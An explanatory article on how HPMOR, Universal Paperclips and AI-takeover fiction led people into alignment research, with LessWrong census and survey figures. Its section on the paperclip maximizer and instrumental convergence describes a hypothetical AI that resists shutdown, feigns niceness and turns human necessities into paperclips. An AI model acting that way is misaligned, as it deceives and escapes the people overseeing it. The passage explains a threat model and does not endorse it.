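# Fiction and Browser Games as Routes into AI Alignment Research

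## What were these stories and games, and what does "unplanned" mean here?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers and users intend. Some researchers first encountered the subject in fiction or a game. The best-known examples are a very long Harry Potter fan fiction, a browser game about manufacturing paperclips, and various short stories in which an AI takes over the world. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on how the field developed outside universities, reports that many of the field's most prominent researchers credit the fan fiction and its author's essays on AI risk with shaping their decision to join.

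That author is Eliezer Yudkowsky, and he also had a hand in a forum and two organisations that turn up throughout this history.

The forum is LessWrong. Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts about how to reason well, which readers call the Sequences. According to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, he founded the site in 2009 for people who liked those posts and wanted to discuss things in the same spirit. Its official subject is rationality, ways of reasoning that tend to lead to true beliefs and good decisions, but much of the site is about AI. One reader complained in a comment on the guide that a newcomer would find little else. Alignment researchers often post results there before, or instead of, sending them to a journal. The Rationalist community is the loose network of readers and writers that grew up around the site.

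The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is older. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he had decided that aligning such an AI with human values would be a serious problem, and the institute shifted most of its research to alignment. It took its present name in 2013 and spent the next five years mainly on foundational mathematics. By MIRI's own account, those efforts failed. It now focuses on warning the public and wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment.

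The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) runs four-and-a-half-day retreats where a couple of dozen guests practise reasoning techniques on problems from their own lives. Anna Salamon, who began working on CFAR in 2012 at Yudkowsky's suggestion, counts roughly 1,900 guests at its longer programmes. Some of them moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work at MIRI. Salamon says most donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help with AI risk in some other way. CFAR went quiet after 2020, then announced its return (CFAR, 2025). *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Davis_Kingsley and pregreene) advertised another retreat for autumn 2026.

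### Paperclips, goals and means

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about a very capable AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised it, and Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* traces the idea to his 2003 paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence". In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun explains that even if the AI hates nobody, it might gather resources, resist being switched off, and eventually turn everything within reach into paperclip infrastructure, including the things humans need to live.

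Two separate claims hold the story up, and people who dislike the conclusion usually reject one of them.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine an alien who credibly offers a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip humans make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of them, because the questions involved are factual ones about how many paperclips a plan would produce and whether another plan would produce more. If a well-paid human can answer those questions, so can a machine that wants paperclips for their own sake. The strong form of the thesis adds that such a machine needs no twist or defect in its thinking and is as workable as its goal.

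The thesis is only that it is possible for an intelligent agent to want paperclips. It leaves open whether anyone would build such an agent, or whether every type of AI could hold every type of goal. It also allows for both a kind AI and a botched one that never becomes kind by itself, however intelligent it gets. Anyone who believes that understanding what is right necessarily motivates an agent to do it has to reject the thesis, and Yudkowsky accepts that the two positions conflict. Other philosophers prefer to define intelligence to include sensible goals, so that a paperclip maximizer does not count as intelligent. Yudkowsky replies that changing the definition leaves the machine just as powerful.

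Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and one whose only goal is to cure malaria would both fail if someone switched them off, so both have a reason to prevent that. Both could also use more money and more computers. Yudkowsky's examples are that a paperclip maximizer would do scientific research and pretend to be nice for a while, without valuing science or niceness, because it saw that they lead to paperclips.

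Together, these two claims form the worry that drove MIRI's research. An AI's goal could be nearly anything, and a very wide range of goals would give the AI reasons to do what humans would most want it not to do. Both claims are abstract, and a newcomer can agree with them without feeling much, which is presumably part of why people kept turning them into stories.

### The works

| Work | Author | Form | Year |
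|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories about AI takeover | Various | Short fiction | 2008 to 2026 |
| *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Rationalist fan fiction, in serial form | 2010 to 2015 |
| *Universal Paperclips* | Frank Lantz | Incremental game for the web browser | 2017 |

Fan fiction borrows another author's characters and world, usually without permission and for no money. HPMOR borrows J. K. Rowling's, and its Harry approaches magic the way a scientist would. It is the central example of Rationalist fiction, in which characters solve problems by explicit reasoning that the reader could have followed. The *New User's Guide to LessWrong* recommends it as a way to pick up the spirit of the site and adds that many people found LessWrong by reading it.

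In an incremental game, also called a clicker or idle game, simple actions buy automation that makes a number grow ever faster. In *Universal Paperclips*, the player is the AI and tries to increase the number of paperclips. Rhizome's November 2017 review, *Bostrom's Basilisk*, describes it as a game in which the universe ends up as a paperclip factory. Lantz, who directed the Game Center at New York University, built it alone and put it on the web for free.

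The short stories are a looser group, by many authors and with no single famous title. They all narrate an argument about AI risk as a sequence of events.

### Three senses of "unplanned"

"Unplanned" could describe at least three different situations here. Saying only that people wrote odd things for fun, and that some of their audience became alignment researchers, would conflate them.

In one sense of "unplanned", the author of a work had no thought of AI risk, but a reader ended up in the field anyway. Nothing in the table fits this sense. Rowling's Harry Potter novels would, since HPMOR would not exist without them and Rowling was presumably not thinking about machine intelligence.

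The effect on the field can also be a by-product. The author knew about AI risk, and perhaps cared about it a good deal, but meant the work to teach or do something else.

Sometimes the author hoped for recruits but had no formal recruitment plan, programme or budget.

HPMOR's role in recruiting alignment researchers falls somewhere between an unplanned by-product and something Yudkowsky hoped for. The best evidence is *Author’s Note 119* (Yudkowsky, 2015), which he published on the story's website on 10 March 2015, as the last chapters were coming out. He looks back on HPMOR as "a wacky fanfiction I was doing in my downtime" and thinks the writing suffered once he started thinking about other people's standards. He distinguishes fiction from his "real work" on alignment and doesn't want any future novel to draw on that work's budget. But in the same note he announces in bold type that MIRI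 is looking for competent mathematicians and at least one new executive. He also mentions, in a parenthesis, how hard it would be to explain briefly why a Harry Potter fan fiction would be a good way to recruit competitors from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world contest for school-age mathematicians, to work on alignment.

That parenthesis shows beyond doubt that by 2015 Yudkowsky saw the story as a recruiting tool and was using it as one, but it is much weaker evidence about 2010. He wrote it after five years of seeing who the story attracted, and people are good at finding a strategy in what they have already done. The way he wrote the story is also hard to reconcile with a careful recruitment plan. By his account, he wrote the first 365,000 words in nine months alongside other work, then slowed down enormously, partly because he was reading the reviews. MIRI's published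 history also suggests that the story wasn't planned as recruitment. It lists the blog posts that led to LessWrong as part of Yudkowsky's field-building, meaning deliberate work to attract people to the subject, but does not mention HPMOR.

The writing had no budget, but several hundred thousand words took a lot of one researcher's time, even if he counted it as leisure.

*Universal Paperclips* is closer to a pure by-product. Lantz told GamesBeat by email, for *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips*, that he had been following the debate about AI safety with a lot of interest. But in Y Combinator's podcast episode *Frank Lantz* (2018), he said he sat down to design a clicker game because he liked the genre and thought other people underrated it. The paperclip theme, which he took from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, came to him afterwards, and he saw at once that it suited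 the genre. A person playing a clicker game is an intelligent being gripped by an arbitrary goal, and so experiences the thought experiment from the AI's position. Lantz wanted players to notice this and reflect on it, and on the rest of their lives too, such as checking Twitter and going to work. He doesn't suggest in either interview that he hoped to send anyone into alignment research.

Anyone who writes a short story about an AI takeover has thought about AI risk, at least while writing it, so these stories were deliberate. Their purposes varied, and some authors plainly wanted to persuade readers. But nobody arranged for readers to change careers afterwards.

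These distinctions matter because funders later set up contests and grants to produce such work deliberately. If HPMOR succeeded because Yudkowsky was not trying to recruit anybody, paying people to try might remove what made it work. If he was trying all along, HPMOR was successful recruiting without a grant, and comparing it with the later work means comparing the funding and the writers. The 2015 note is consistent with both readings, though it is hard to reconcile with the idea that HPMOR's effect on the field surprised him.

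### Why the route mattered

For most of the period in the table, there was hardly any other way into the field. Salamon estimates that when she joined in 2008, work on existential risk from AI (the risk that AI destroys humanity or its future) amounted to perhaps five full-time jobs worldwide, spread over about twenty people. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a count of organisations and staff posted on LessWrong, put the figure for 2015 at around 50. A reader who was around then said it was at most 30, and the post's author agreed that 50 was too high.

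In those years, a student interested in AI alignment would have had trouble finding a course, and almost as much trouble finding a supervisor. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley only in 2016. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote alignment off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what you feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion." People had to come across the idea outside formal study, quite possibly while looking for something to read.

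By 2026 the field had grown a great deal. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety, a somewhat wider category than alignment, and another 500 in non-technical work such as policy. The author based those figures on team pages and LinkedIn and calls the final numbers intuitive guesses, so the exact ratio to 2008 is unreliable, but estimation error can't plausibly explain a rise from five to 600. MATS, a training programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, saw applications rise roughly twentyfold in three years, and Transformer describes admission as nearly as competitive as Harvard's.

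Universities have also begun to offer courses. Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025) was an advanced seminar on AI safety and alignment. Harvard ran its first AI safety course that autumn, and 274 people filled in the interest form, according to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. The staff required applicants to reproduce a published safety result before deciding whom to admit.

Full degrees have been slower to appear. The *International Programme on AI Evaluations*, an academic programme on how to test AI systems, ran from February to May 2026 at about 20 hours a week. Its organisers present it in *AI evaluation programme* as a foundation for the first master's degree in that field. *DPIR and Faculty of Law launch new MSc*, from Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations, announces a master's in law, governance and AI, but that is a governance degree and its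 first students arrive in 2027.

All this changes a story's counterfactual effect, which is the difference it makes compared with what its reader would have done without it. A mathematically gifted teenager who missed HPMOR in 2011 could easily have missed alignment altogether, whereas the same teenager in 2026 has probably heard about dangerous AI on the news and might well study it at university. LessWrong's guide for new users still mentions people who came through Harry Potter, but it is now also written for those who may have come because of AI, and it explains to them that the site is supposed to be about rationality.

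## How many alignment researchers came in through fiction or games?

Nobody has counted how many alignment researchers came in through fiction or games. The available surveys cover people who read LessWrong or belong to neighbouring movements, so using them to estimate a figure for alignment researchers takes guesswork. A defensible guess is that HPMOR brought in between ten and a hundred of the roughly 600 people in technical AI safety. There isn't enough evidence to make even a rough guess for games and short stories.

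### The LessWrong censuses

Volunteers have run a census of LessWrong's users on and off since 2009. Anyone who comes across the link can take part, and respondents can say how they first found the site.

In 2014, 1,503 people took the census over 27 days. *2014 Survey Results* lists 385 who came through HPMOR and 17 who came through other fiction. Only links from other websites brought in more people than HPMOR, with 464. Another 199 heard from a friend, and 114 used a search engine.

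The published percentages aren't directly comparable because they use different denominators. The 2014 organisers put HPMOR's share at 25.6%, which is 385 divided by everyone who took the census, including people who skipped the question. *2022 Survey Results* gives 28.8%, which is 51 divided by the 177 people who answered the question. Dividing the 2014 figure by the 1,389 people who answered gives 27.7%, so most of the apparent rise disappears. For all four censuses, the table divides by the number of people who answered.

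| Census | Respondents | Answered the question | Came through HPMOR | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,503 | 1,389 | 385 | 27.7% |
| 2022 | 186 | 177 | 51 | 28.8% |
| 2023 | 558 | 523 | 149 | 28.5% |
| 2024 | 279 | 260 | 57 | 21.9% |

We can't conclude much from the differences between years. With 177 answers, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about seven points either way, and these samples aren't random. In 2022, about 40% of respondents had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, compared with 28% in 2014, so the later census probably reached a more devoted crowd. The drop in 2024 might be real, or it might depend on who happened to see the link that December. The four censuses do support the estimate that between a fifth and a third of the LessWrong users who fill in surveys came because of one piece of fan fiction.

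The gap between long-time members and newcomers is bigger. In 2023, HPMOR accounted for 65 of the 302 answers (21.5%) from people who had been involved for five years or less, and 84 of the 221 answers (38%) from people who had been involved for longer. Either HPMOR was a more important route in the early years, or the people it attracted tend to stay, or both. In 2024, 8 of the 42 people who had joined within the past year named HPMOR. Eight is a small number, but Yudkowsky had finished the story almost ten years earlier, and that is a long time for web fiction to keep attracting people.

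Many more people have read HPMOR than came to LessWrong because of it. In 2014, 897 respondents had finished the story and another 224 had started it. About a third of these 1,121 readers said it had led them to the site. Many of the others presumably picked it up because people on LessWrong kept mentioning it. So an alignment researcher who has read or even loves HPMOR may well have come in by another route.

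In 2014, only 17 people, or 1.2% of those who answered, came to LessWrong through any novel or short story other than HPMOR. HPMOR brought in more than twenty times as many. None of the four published lists of answers includes a game. *Universal Paperclips* didn't exist in 2014, and anyone who found LessWrong through it later would have had to choose "other", or perhaps credit the link they clicked after playing.

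The larger difficulty is that most LessWrong users aren't alignment researchers. In 2014, respondents rated their agreement with MIRI's mission at 3.9 out of 5 on average, but only 42, or 2.8%, gave their profession as AI. When asked to pick a type of global catastrophe, only 244 chose unfriendly AI, fewer than the 310 who chose an engineered pandemic. By 2022 the share working in AI had risen to 18%, or 32 people, but that includes many who build ordinary AI products and some whose work may hasten the outcomes alignment researchers worry about. The published results also don't break down the route question by profession, so we can't tell how many of the 32 AI workers in 2022 were among the 51 respondents who came through HPMOR.

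However, the 2014 figure for professions probably understates the eventual effect, because more than a third of that year's census respondents were students who had not yet chosen careers.

### Closer to the field

People who already work on reducing catastrophic risks are a better group to study. In late 2020 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, surveyed people involved or interested in longtermist work. Such work aims to protect the long-run future, for example by reducing the risks from advanced AI or engineered pandemics.

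The funder asked well-connected advisers in fields including technical AI safety to recommend people whose careers looked especially valuable, with a preference for those who had come to notice since mid-2017. It invited 242 people, offering $200 each, and 217 filled in the questionnaire, a high response rate for one that probably took three hours. So few people ignored the invitation that their absence can't have changed the results much, which makes this survey much better than the LessWrong censuses in that respect.

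But the advisers' choices could have changed them a lot. Eli Rose warns in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey data is primarily about success stories. Someone who read HPMOR, spent a year on LessWrong and then became a dentist would not have been invited, nor would someone who found the whole thing off-putting and left. Because the survey included only people who stayed, it can show which routes they took but not how often each route worked.

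Timing probably also makes HPMOR look less important than it was. Rose thinks most of the influences in the data took effect between 2015 and 2018. People who read HPMOR's early chapters as they came out, and had established themselves in the field by 2017, were less likely to get an invitation.

Rose read each respondent's written account of how they first encountered effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or related ideas such as rationality and existential risk. Each account received up to three tags, though about 85% of people needed only one. According to Open Philanthropy, cases involving friends were harder to classify. If a friend recommended HPMOR to someone who then read all of it and ended up spending a lot of time on LessWrong, Rose tagged that as HPMOR and not as personal contact, because any friend could have made the suggestion, whereas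 "HPMOR has to be HPMOR". If the friend had contributed a lot more, such as by talking the ideas through, Rose would have credited the friend. Rose admits that the distinction may be ill-advised and inconsistent.

The rule matters because other people played some part in 79 of the 217 first encounters (36%), about ten percentage points more than the share Rose tagged as personal contact. Under a stricter rule, some of the encounters credited to HPMOR could have been credited to friends instead.

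HPMOR and LessWrong both accounted for a somewhat larger share of first encounters in Open Philanthropy's survey than in the 2020 EA Survey, a much larger questionnaire open to anyone in effective altruism. This may be because Open Philanthropy's respondents had been around for longer, rather than because HPMOR was especially good at producing people with promising careers in the field. Half of the respondents had first encountered these ideas by 2015, before other routes had grown.

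In the 2014 EA Survey, 39.1% of respondents said they had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong. By 2024, the figure was below 10%. Over the same period, the share who had first heard of it through 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, rose from between 3% and 5% to almost 16%. On a question that allowed several answers, the share who named LessWrong as important in getting them involved fell from 44% in 2014 to around 20% from 2017 onwards.

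Some of the fall in LessWrong's share of introductions may come from how the survey reached people. Organisers advertised an early round on LessWrong itself, which would have inflated the site's share. The share could also have fallen because the movement grew, even if LessWrong introduced as many people as ever. Still, a drop from two in five to under one in ten is too large to dismiss.

The EA Survey has no category for HPMOR, so it is hard to count the people who came in through it. Of the 111 people in the 2024 survey who named a particular book as their introduction to effective altruism, only about five named HPMOR, but others who had ticked LessWrong mentioned it in their comments. The survey also covers the whole of effective altruism, including people who mainly give to malaria charities.

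Open Philanthropy's survey, too, included people outside alignment research, such as those working on biosecurity or recruiting others to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy sorted respondents by their likely future work because many hadn't decided what to work on. It ran a similar survey in 2023. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, the people surveyed across the two years included employees of AI labs and staff of policy and recruitment organisations. Neither survey gives a figure for alignment researchers who came through fiction.

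### What individual researchers describe

Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety projects, interviewed eleven AI safety researchers about their careers and published a short summary of each. The interviewer cautions that the researchers aren't a random sample, and that interviewing only successful ones leaves out people who tried the same path and failed.

Only Alex Turner's summary mentions HPMOR. He read it in 2016, as an undergraduate. The following year, while doing a PhD in AI, he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines much cleverer than people. It convinced him the problem was serious. He taught himself a lot of mathematics from MIRI's research guide, got to know researchers in the field, and won an internship in 2018 at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. Then he changed his PhD topic and supervisor to work on safety.

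Turner would probably count as an HPMOR arrival under Rose's tagging rules, since it seems to have been his first contact with ideas of this kind. If we instead count what persuaded him, he came in through Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. HPMOR may well have made him more inclined to read that book or take it seriously, though a PhD student in AI might have come across one of the best-known books on AI risk anyway.

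Other researchers in the same set of interviews got there without HPMOR, or at least without mentioning it:

- Justin Shovelain began reading about AI safety around 2003, on a mailing list where Yudkowsky and others wrote, and later left a PhD to join the institute that became MIRI. HPMOR didn't exist until seven years after he started.
- Ondrej Bajgar read a long article about AI on the blog Wait But Why while studying mathematics. It convinced him that AI would be enormously important, so he learned machine learning and went to work for IBM. He began to worry about safety only later, at AI conferences.
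- Stephen Casper was already interested in effective altruism at school. *Superintelligence* led him to switch from biology to statistics and machine learning.
- William Saunders read a lot of early Rationalist and effective altruist writing as a student, which may or may not have included HPMOR. He worked at Google before starting on alignment through a MIRI summer programme.

*Superintelligence* and the material from 80,000 Hours came up most often across all the interviews, with three people each. This fits reasonably well with what Open Philanthropy found when it asked how much various influences had helped people. Among 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups, the written works got roughly 20% to 30% of the credit and the organisations 60% to 70%. Yudkowsky's works as a whole were among the most helpful items, but the summary of results doesn't give HPMOR separate credit.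 Reading often got people interested, and then an internship or a training programme gave them a way to do the work.

None of the five researchers above credits a game or a short story, but five people are far too few to rule that route out. *Universal Paperclips* has probably nudged at least one person towards the field. Without a survey category for games, though, the evidence that they lead people into research is limited to the anecdotes individual researchers choose to share.

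### Who would have come anyway?

Even a complete record of how every alignment researcher entered the field wouldn't measure HPMOR's counterfactual effect, because some of its readers would have ended up in the same jobs without it.

When a friend recommends HPMOR, Rose credits the story because the friend was replaceable. That makes sense for describing what drew the person in, but for measuring counterfactual effect, the story may have been the more replaceable of the two. The friend quite likely knows about LessWrong too, and might have recommended the Sequences if Yudkowsky had never written HPMOR. The story is most likely to have made a difference for people with no such friend, who found it on a fan fiction site while looking for more Harry Potter.

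In the 2014 census, about two-thirds of the respondents who had read at least some of HPMOR had come to LessWrong some other way. This suggests that the sort of person who enjoyed the story often had another path to the site. The evidence is limited because the census didn't reach HPMOR readers who never visited LessWrong, and the story may have been the only path available to some of them.

Even in 2011, when there were few other routes into the field, HPMOR brought in some people who would otherwise have arrived later. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, might have drawn in many of the same people. In that case HPMOR contributed three extra years of their work, which was worth more when the field was tiny.

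Fiction's effect on the field also depends on who would have done the job instead. When a training programme turns away most of its applicants, the next person on the list would take the place of a missing HPMOR reader, and the field would lose only the difference between their contributions. In 2011 there was no such list, so usually nobody would have replaced a missing researcher.

These considerations lower the estimate of HPMOR's effect, but the usual way of counting also misses some of that effect. An HPMOR reader who joined the field may have recruited two friends, and a survey would record both under personal contact. It would also miss HPMOR's role in recruiting anyone who came through a CFAR workshop they heard about from an HPMOR reader.

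Asking people whether something else would have had a similar effect on them doesn't settle the question. Open Philanthropy did ask, but its own analysis gives reasons to be wary of what people say about their own lives. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth named one organisation, work or forum among the most important factors in their lives, then ranked a different one above it when later choosing from a list. If people are inconsistent about what did influence them, they're unlikely to be reliable about what would have happened otherwise.

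### An illustrative estimate

Even so, the illustrative calculation below multiplies the numbers out, mainly to show which ones matter. It uses invented inputs wherever no measurement exists.

The calculation starts with L, the share of alignment researchers who came through LessWrong. Of those, some share h arrived at LessWrong because of HPMOR. The censuses suggest about 28% for h, but that is a share of all LessWrong users, and HPMOR's recruits might be more or less likely than other users to take up research. Call that relative likelihood r. HPMOR's share of the researchers who came through LessWrong is then

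rh / (rh + 1 − h)

and multiplying this by L gives its share of the whole field. The last step is to remove d, the fraction who would have become researchers anyway.

To see how r works, take 100 LessWrong users, 28 of whom came through HPMOR. If those 28 are twice as likely as the other 72 to become researchers, they count as 56, and HPMOR's share of the resulting researchers is 56 out of 128, or about 44%. If they are half as likely, they count as 14, and the share is 14 out of 86, or about 16%.

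| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who came through LessWrong (L) | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| LessWrong users who came through HPMOR (h) | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Relative likelihood of taking up research (r) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Researchers who came through HPMOR | 1.6% | 5.6% | 17.5% |
| Of these, would have come anyway (d) | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| Researchers who came only because of HPMOR | 0.3% | 2.8% | 13.1% |

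The values for L are loosely based on the EA Survey. The high value is close to LessWrong's share of introductions to effective altruism in 2014, the low value is a little above its recent share, and the middle value is the share of respondents who recently called LessWrong important to their getting involved. Alignment researchers probably have stronger ties to LessWrong than the average effective altruist, which is a reason to doubt the low column. But many people now enter the field from ordinary machine learning and may never have used the site.

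No one has measured r or d. HPMOR attracted students who liked mathematics and science, which would push r above 1, but it also attracted people who wanted to read about Harry Potter.

If the field has 600 people, counting each full-time equivalent as one person, the low column implies that about ten researchers came through HPMOR, two of whom wouldn't have come otherwise. The corresponding numbers are 34 and 17 in the middle column, and 105 and 79 in the high column. The final percentage is forty times larger in the high column than in the low one. A better LessWrong census wouldn't narrow that gap much, because h is already the best-measured number in the table. Surveying a few hundred alignment researchers about what they first read and when would narrow it far more. These estimates also leave out anyone who read HPMOR and reached alignment without going through LessWrong, as Turner may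 have done.

A single percentage for the whole field also doesn't show how much the early years matter. In 2015, perhaps 30 people worked on AI safety. The high column is the most plausible one for that year, because LessWrong was a major route in. It gives about five people who came through HPMOR, four of whom would otherwise have been doing something else. Five people is less than 1% of a field of 600, but it was a sixth of the field in 2015, and people who joined that early had years to become senior and train others. That may be why so many of the field's most prominent researchers credit HPMOR and Yudkowsky's essays, as Transformer reported, even if only a small percentage of today's researchers arrived that way.

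## How did a Harry Potter fan fiction lead readers to alignment research?

In HPMOR, Harry's aunt Petunia marries an Oxford professor instead of Vernon Dursley, her dim, bullying husband in Rowling's books. The orphaned Harry therefore grows up with kind parents and a lot of science books, and becomes very overconfident. When he finds out at eleven that magic exists, he wants to know how it works. Clearer Thinking (2015), a website that teaches reasoning skills, introduced the story to its readers with the scene in which Professor McGonagall turns into a cat and Harry complains that she has just violated the conservation of energy.

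Yudkowsky published the first chapter on FanFiction.Net on 28 February 2010 and the 122nd and last on 14 March 2015. The story covers only Harry's first year at school but runs to about 660,000 words, nearly as long as Rowling's first five Harry Potter novels combined.

The plot contains almost no AI. 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic* notes that AI exists in the story's world but the book isn't explicitly about alignment. The story's villain is Voldemort, and the enemy Harry most wants to defeat is death. Someone could read all 122 chapters without learning what Yudkowsky did for a living, so something other than the plot had to lead readers to his work on AI.

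### From the first chapter to the forum

The fan fiction could draw on readers who had finished Rowling's novels and already cared about Hogwarts. Many of them were at the age when people choose a university course.

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* gave readers a hero who reasons aloud. In chapter 7, Draco Malfoy tells Harry a secret and invites one in return. Harry recognises the trick from his psychology books, which call it reciprocation pressure. He recalls an experiment in which an unconditional gift of $5 got twice as many people to fill in a survey as a promise of $50 for doing it. The reader learns the technique, its name and some evidence for it while waiting to see whether Harry will fall for it.

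Yudkowsky called early chapters "The Fundamental Attribution Error", "The Planning Fallacy" and "Positive Bias", and later ones "Belief in Belief" and "Hold Off on Proposing Solutions". Several of these are also titles of essays in the Sequences, so a curious reader who searched for one could easily land on LessWrong. Yudkowsky's pen name on FanFiction.Net was Less Wrong, and it appeared at the top of every chapter. The story's own website had a menu linking to his author's notes, a page about the science and a page about CFAR.

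People also came to the forum to argue about the plot. Yudkowsky told readers that the mysteries had solutions and that he meant readers to find them. According to a commenter on Gretta's 2025 interview with him, *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore*, he once promised to reveal the rest of the plot to anyone who could guess how the next chapter would begin. LessWrong ran discussion threads for new chapters. *Methods of Rationality predictions* collects forecasts that fans recorded there and elsewhere, such as what an unheard prophecy referred to and how Harry would get Hermione out of a trial. Yudkowsky also gave cameos in the book to people who made fan art or whose friends did.

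People who had joined LessWrong to argue about a prophecy found others there arguing in much the same style about machine intelligence. The site also hosted the essays in which Yudkowsky set out the case for AI risk. That case is long and its conclusion is strange, and most people wouldn't sit through it from someone they didn't know. HPMOR's readers had already enjoyed following Yudkowsky through several hundred thousand words of careful reasoning towards odd conclusions, so they were presumably more patient with him, and some may have been less critical than they should have been.

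After the essays, readers went on to a CFAR workshop, a MIRI programme or private study, and a few got jobs.

Readers dropped out at every step, probably most in the first few chapters. A commenter on Gretta's interview who recommends the book to others says many find Harry off-putting because he seems to be right about everything. Harry does make serious mistakes, but they become obvious only after these people have stopped reading. Others may have left at chapter 19, where a teacher has older pupils overpower and humiliate Harry. Yudkowsky told Gretta that readers often complained about the sudden change of mood there, and that they were right. Those who stayed then faced a long storyline about school bullies, which many found boring, and longer waits for new chapters once Yudkowsky began writing more slowly after chapter 63.

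Not everyone who finished the book became a convert. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, by the pseudonymous blogger su3su2u1, praises some clever reworkings of Rowling's magic but gives the book 1.5 stars out of 5. Even people who liked the story and accepted the argument about AI often had other careers. Emmett Shear, who made his career running technology companies and was OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days in November 2023, read the chapters as they came out and got a cameo as a birthday present. 404 Media quotes him as accepting Yudkowsky's argument for AI doom and putting the probability of doom between 5% and 50%.

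Few of the people HPMOR brought to LessWrong went on to work in AI. Even if everyone in the 2014 census who worked in AI had come through HPMOR, which is very unlikely, they would have been only about one in nine of the people it had brought to the forum.

### A lesson on the train

Chapter 8, *Positive Bias*, takes place on the train to Hogwarts, where Harry meets Hermione. She spills a fizzy drink on her robes, and a moment later the stain disappears. Harry wants to know why. Hermione supposes that a charm keeps the robes clean. Before she tests this, Harry sets her a puzzle.

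Harry writes down a rule about sets of three numbers and gives Hermione the folded paper to keep. She knows that 2-4-6 fits the rule. She can propose any other three numbers, and he will say whether they fit. He tells her to think of him as Nature and the rule as one of Nature's laws.

Hermione tries some sets of three numbers that go up by two, Harry says yes to each, and she announces that as the rule. Harry hints that the puzzle is harder than it looks, so she tries other equal steps, gets yes again, and announces that the numbers have to go up by the same amount each time. She then unfolds the paper and sees that the rule is any three numbers in increasing order.

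The psychologist Peter Wason devised this task, and Yudkowsky had already explained it in an essay, also called *Positive Bias*. People who suspect that the numbers go up by two will test 8-10-12, hear that it fits, and stop. Positive bias is this habit of testing only the cases that your theory predicts will fit. They would learn more from testing 20-23-26, which their rule forbids, because if it fits, their rule is wrong. Harry tells Hermione that only 20% of adults find the right rule, and that many of the others are very confident in their wrong answers because every test came out as they expected.

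It's easy to agree with that definition and still make the mistake. The scene lets readers make it first, because they don't see the rule until Hermione does, and most will have guessed something like her answer. It also helps that Hermione, the cleverest girl in Rowling's books, gets it wrong. When she opens the paper, she feels that Harry has cheated her, but she can't find a false answer among the ones he gave.

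Then they go back to the stain, and Hermione has to apply what she has just learned to a problem that doesn't involve numbers. She thinks of smearing chocolate on her robes to see whether that vanishes too, and notices that she is hoping for another yes. If the charm is on the robes, the drink should not disappear anywhere else, so she pours some on the floor. It disappears, so the charm must be on the drink. People often understand a principle in one setting but fail to apply it in the next, and a definition gives them no practice at transferring it.

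The essay is engaging too. It opens in a classroom and also asks its readers to guess the rule, so HPMOR's advantage is partly that teenagers who wouldn't look for an essay on cognitive bias would read a Harry Potter story. The chapter is arguably a worse explanation, because Harry's advice to "look on the negative side of things, stare into the darkness" is memorable but hard to follow.

*A simpler way to think about positive test bias*, a LessWrong post about both the essay and the chapter, calls the usual advice confusing and suggests asking whether your guess is too strong, meaning it requires too much. "Going up in equal steps" has two requirements, so you drop them one at a time. You try 6-4-2, which has equal steps but goes down, and then 1-2-10, which goes up in unequal steps. Nobody seems to have tested whether HPMOR's readers do better at puzzles like this than other people.

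### The final exam

Yudkowsky published chapter 113 around midday Pacific time on 28 February 2015, five years to the day after the first chapter. It ends with Harry naked in a graveyard, holding only his wand, as Voldemort and 36 armed followers are about to kill him. Yudkowsky told readers that this was their final exam and that they had 60 hours to work out how Harry could avoid immediate death. If nobody posted a workable answer, they would get a shorter and sadder ending.

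The conditions required Harry to save himself using only powers that the story had already shown. The followers would fire if he raised his wand or spoke in anything but the language of snakes, in which nobody can lie. He also could not talk Voldemort into being good, because "the Dark Lord's utility function cannot be changed by talking to him". A utility function is a ranking of outcomes by how much an agent wants them. Anyone who proposed that Harry persuade Voldemort of something else had to supply the argument, since Harry could be only as clever as the reader helping him.

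Yudkowsky suggested that readers work alone, but many didn't. Volunteers built a shared spreadsheet and sorted more than 1,800 reviews, the comments in which readers submitted their answers. They marked the jokes and the entries that broke the rules, and grouped the rest under headings such as "Delay by teaching" and "Hijack horcrux network". A LessWrong user defended collaboration by pointing to the Polymath Project, in which the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone online to help with a hard problem. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably solved it.

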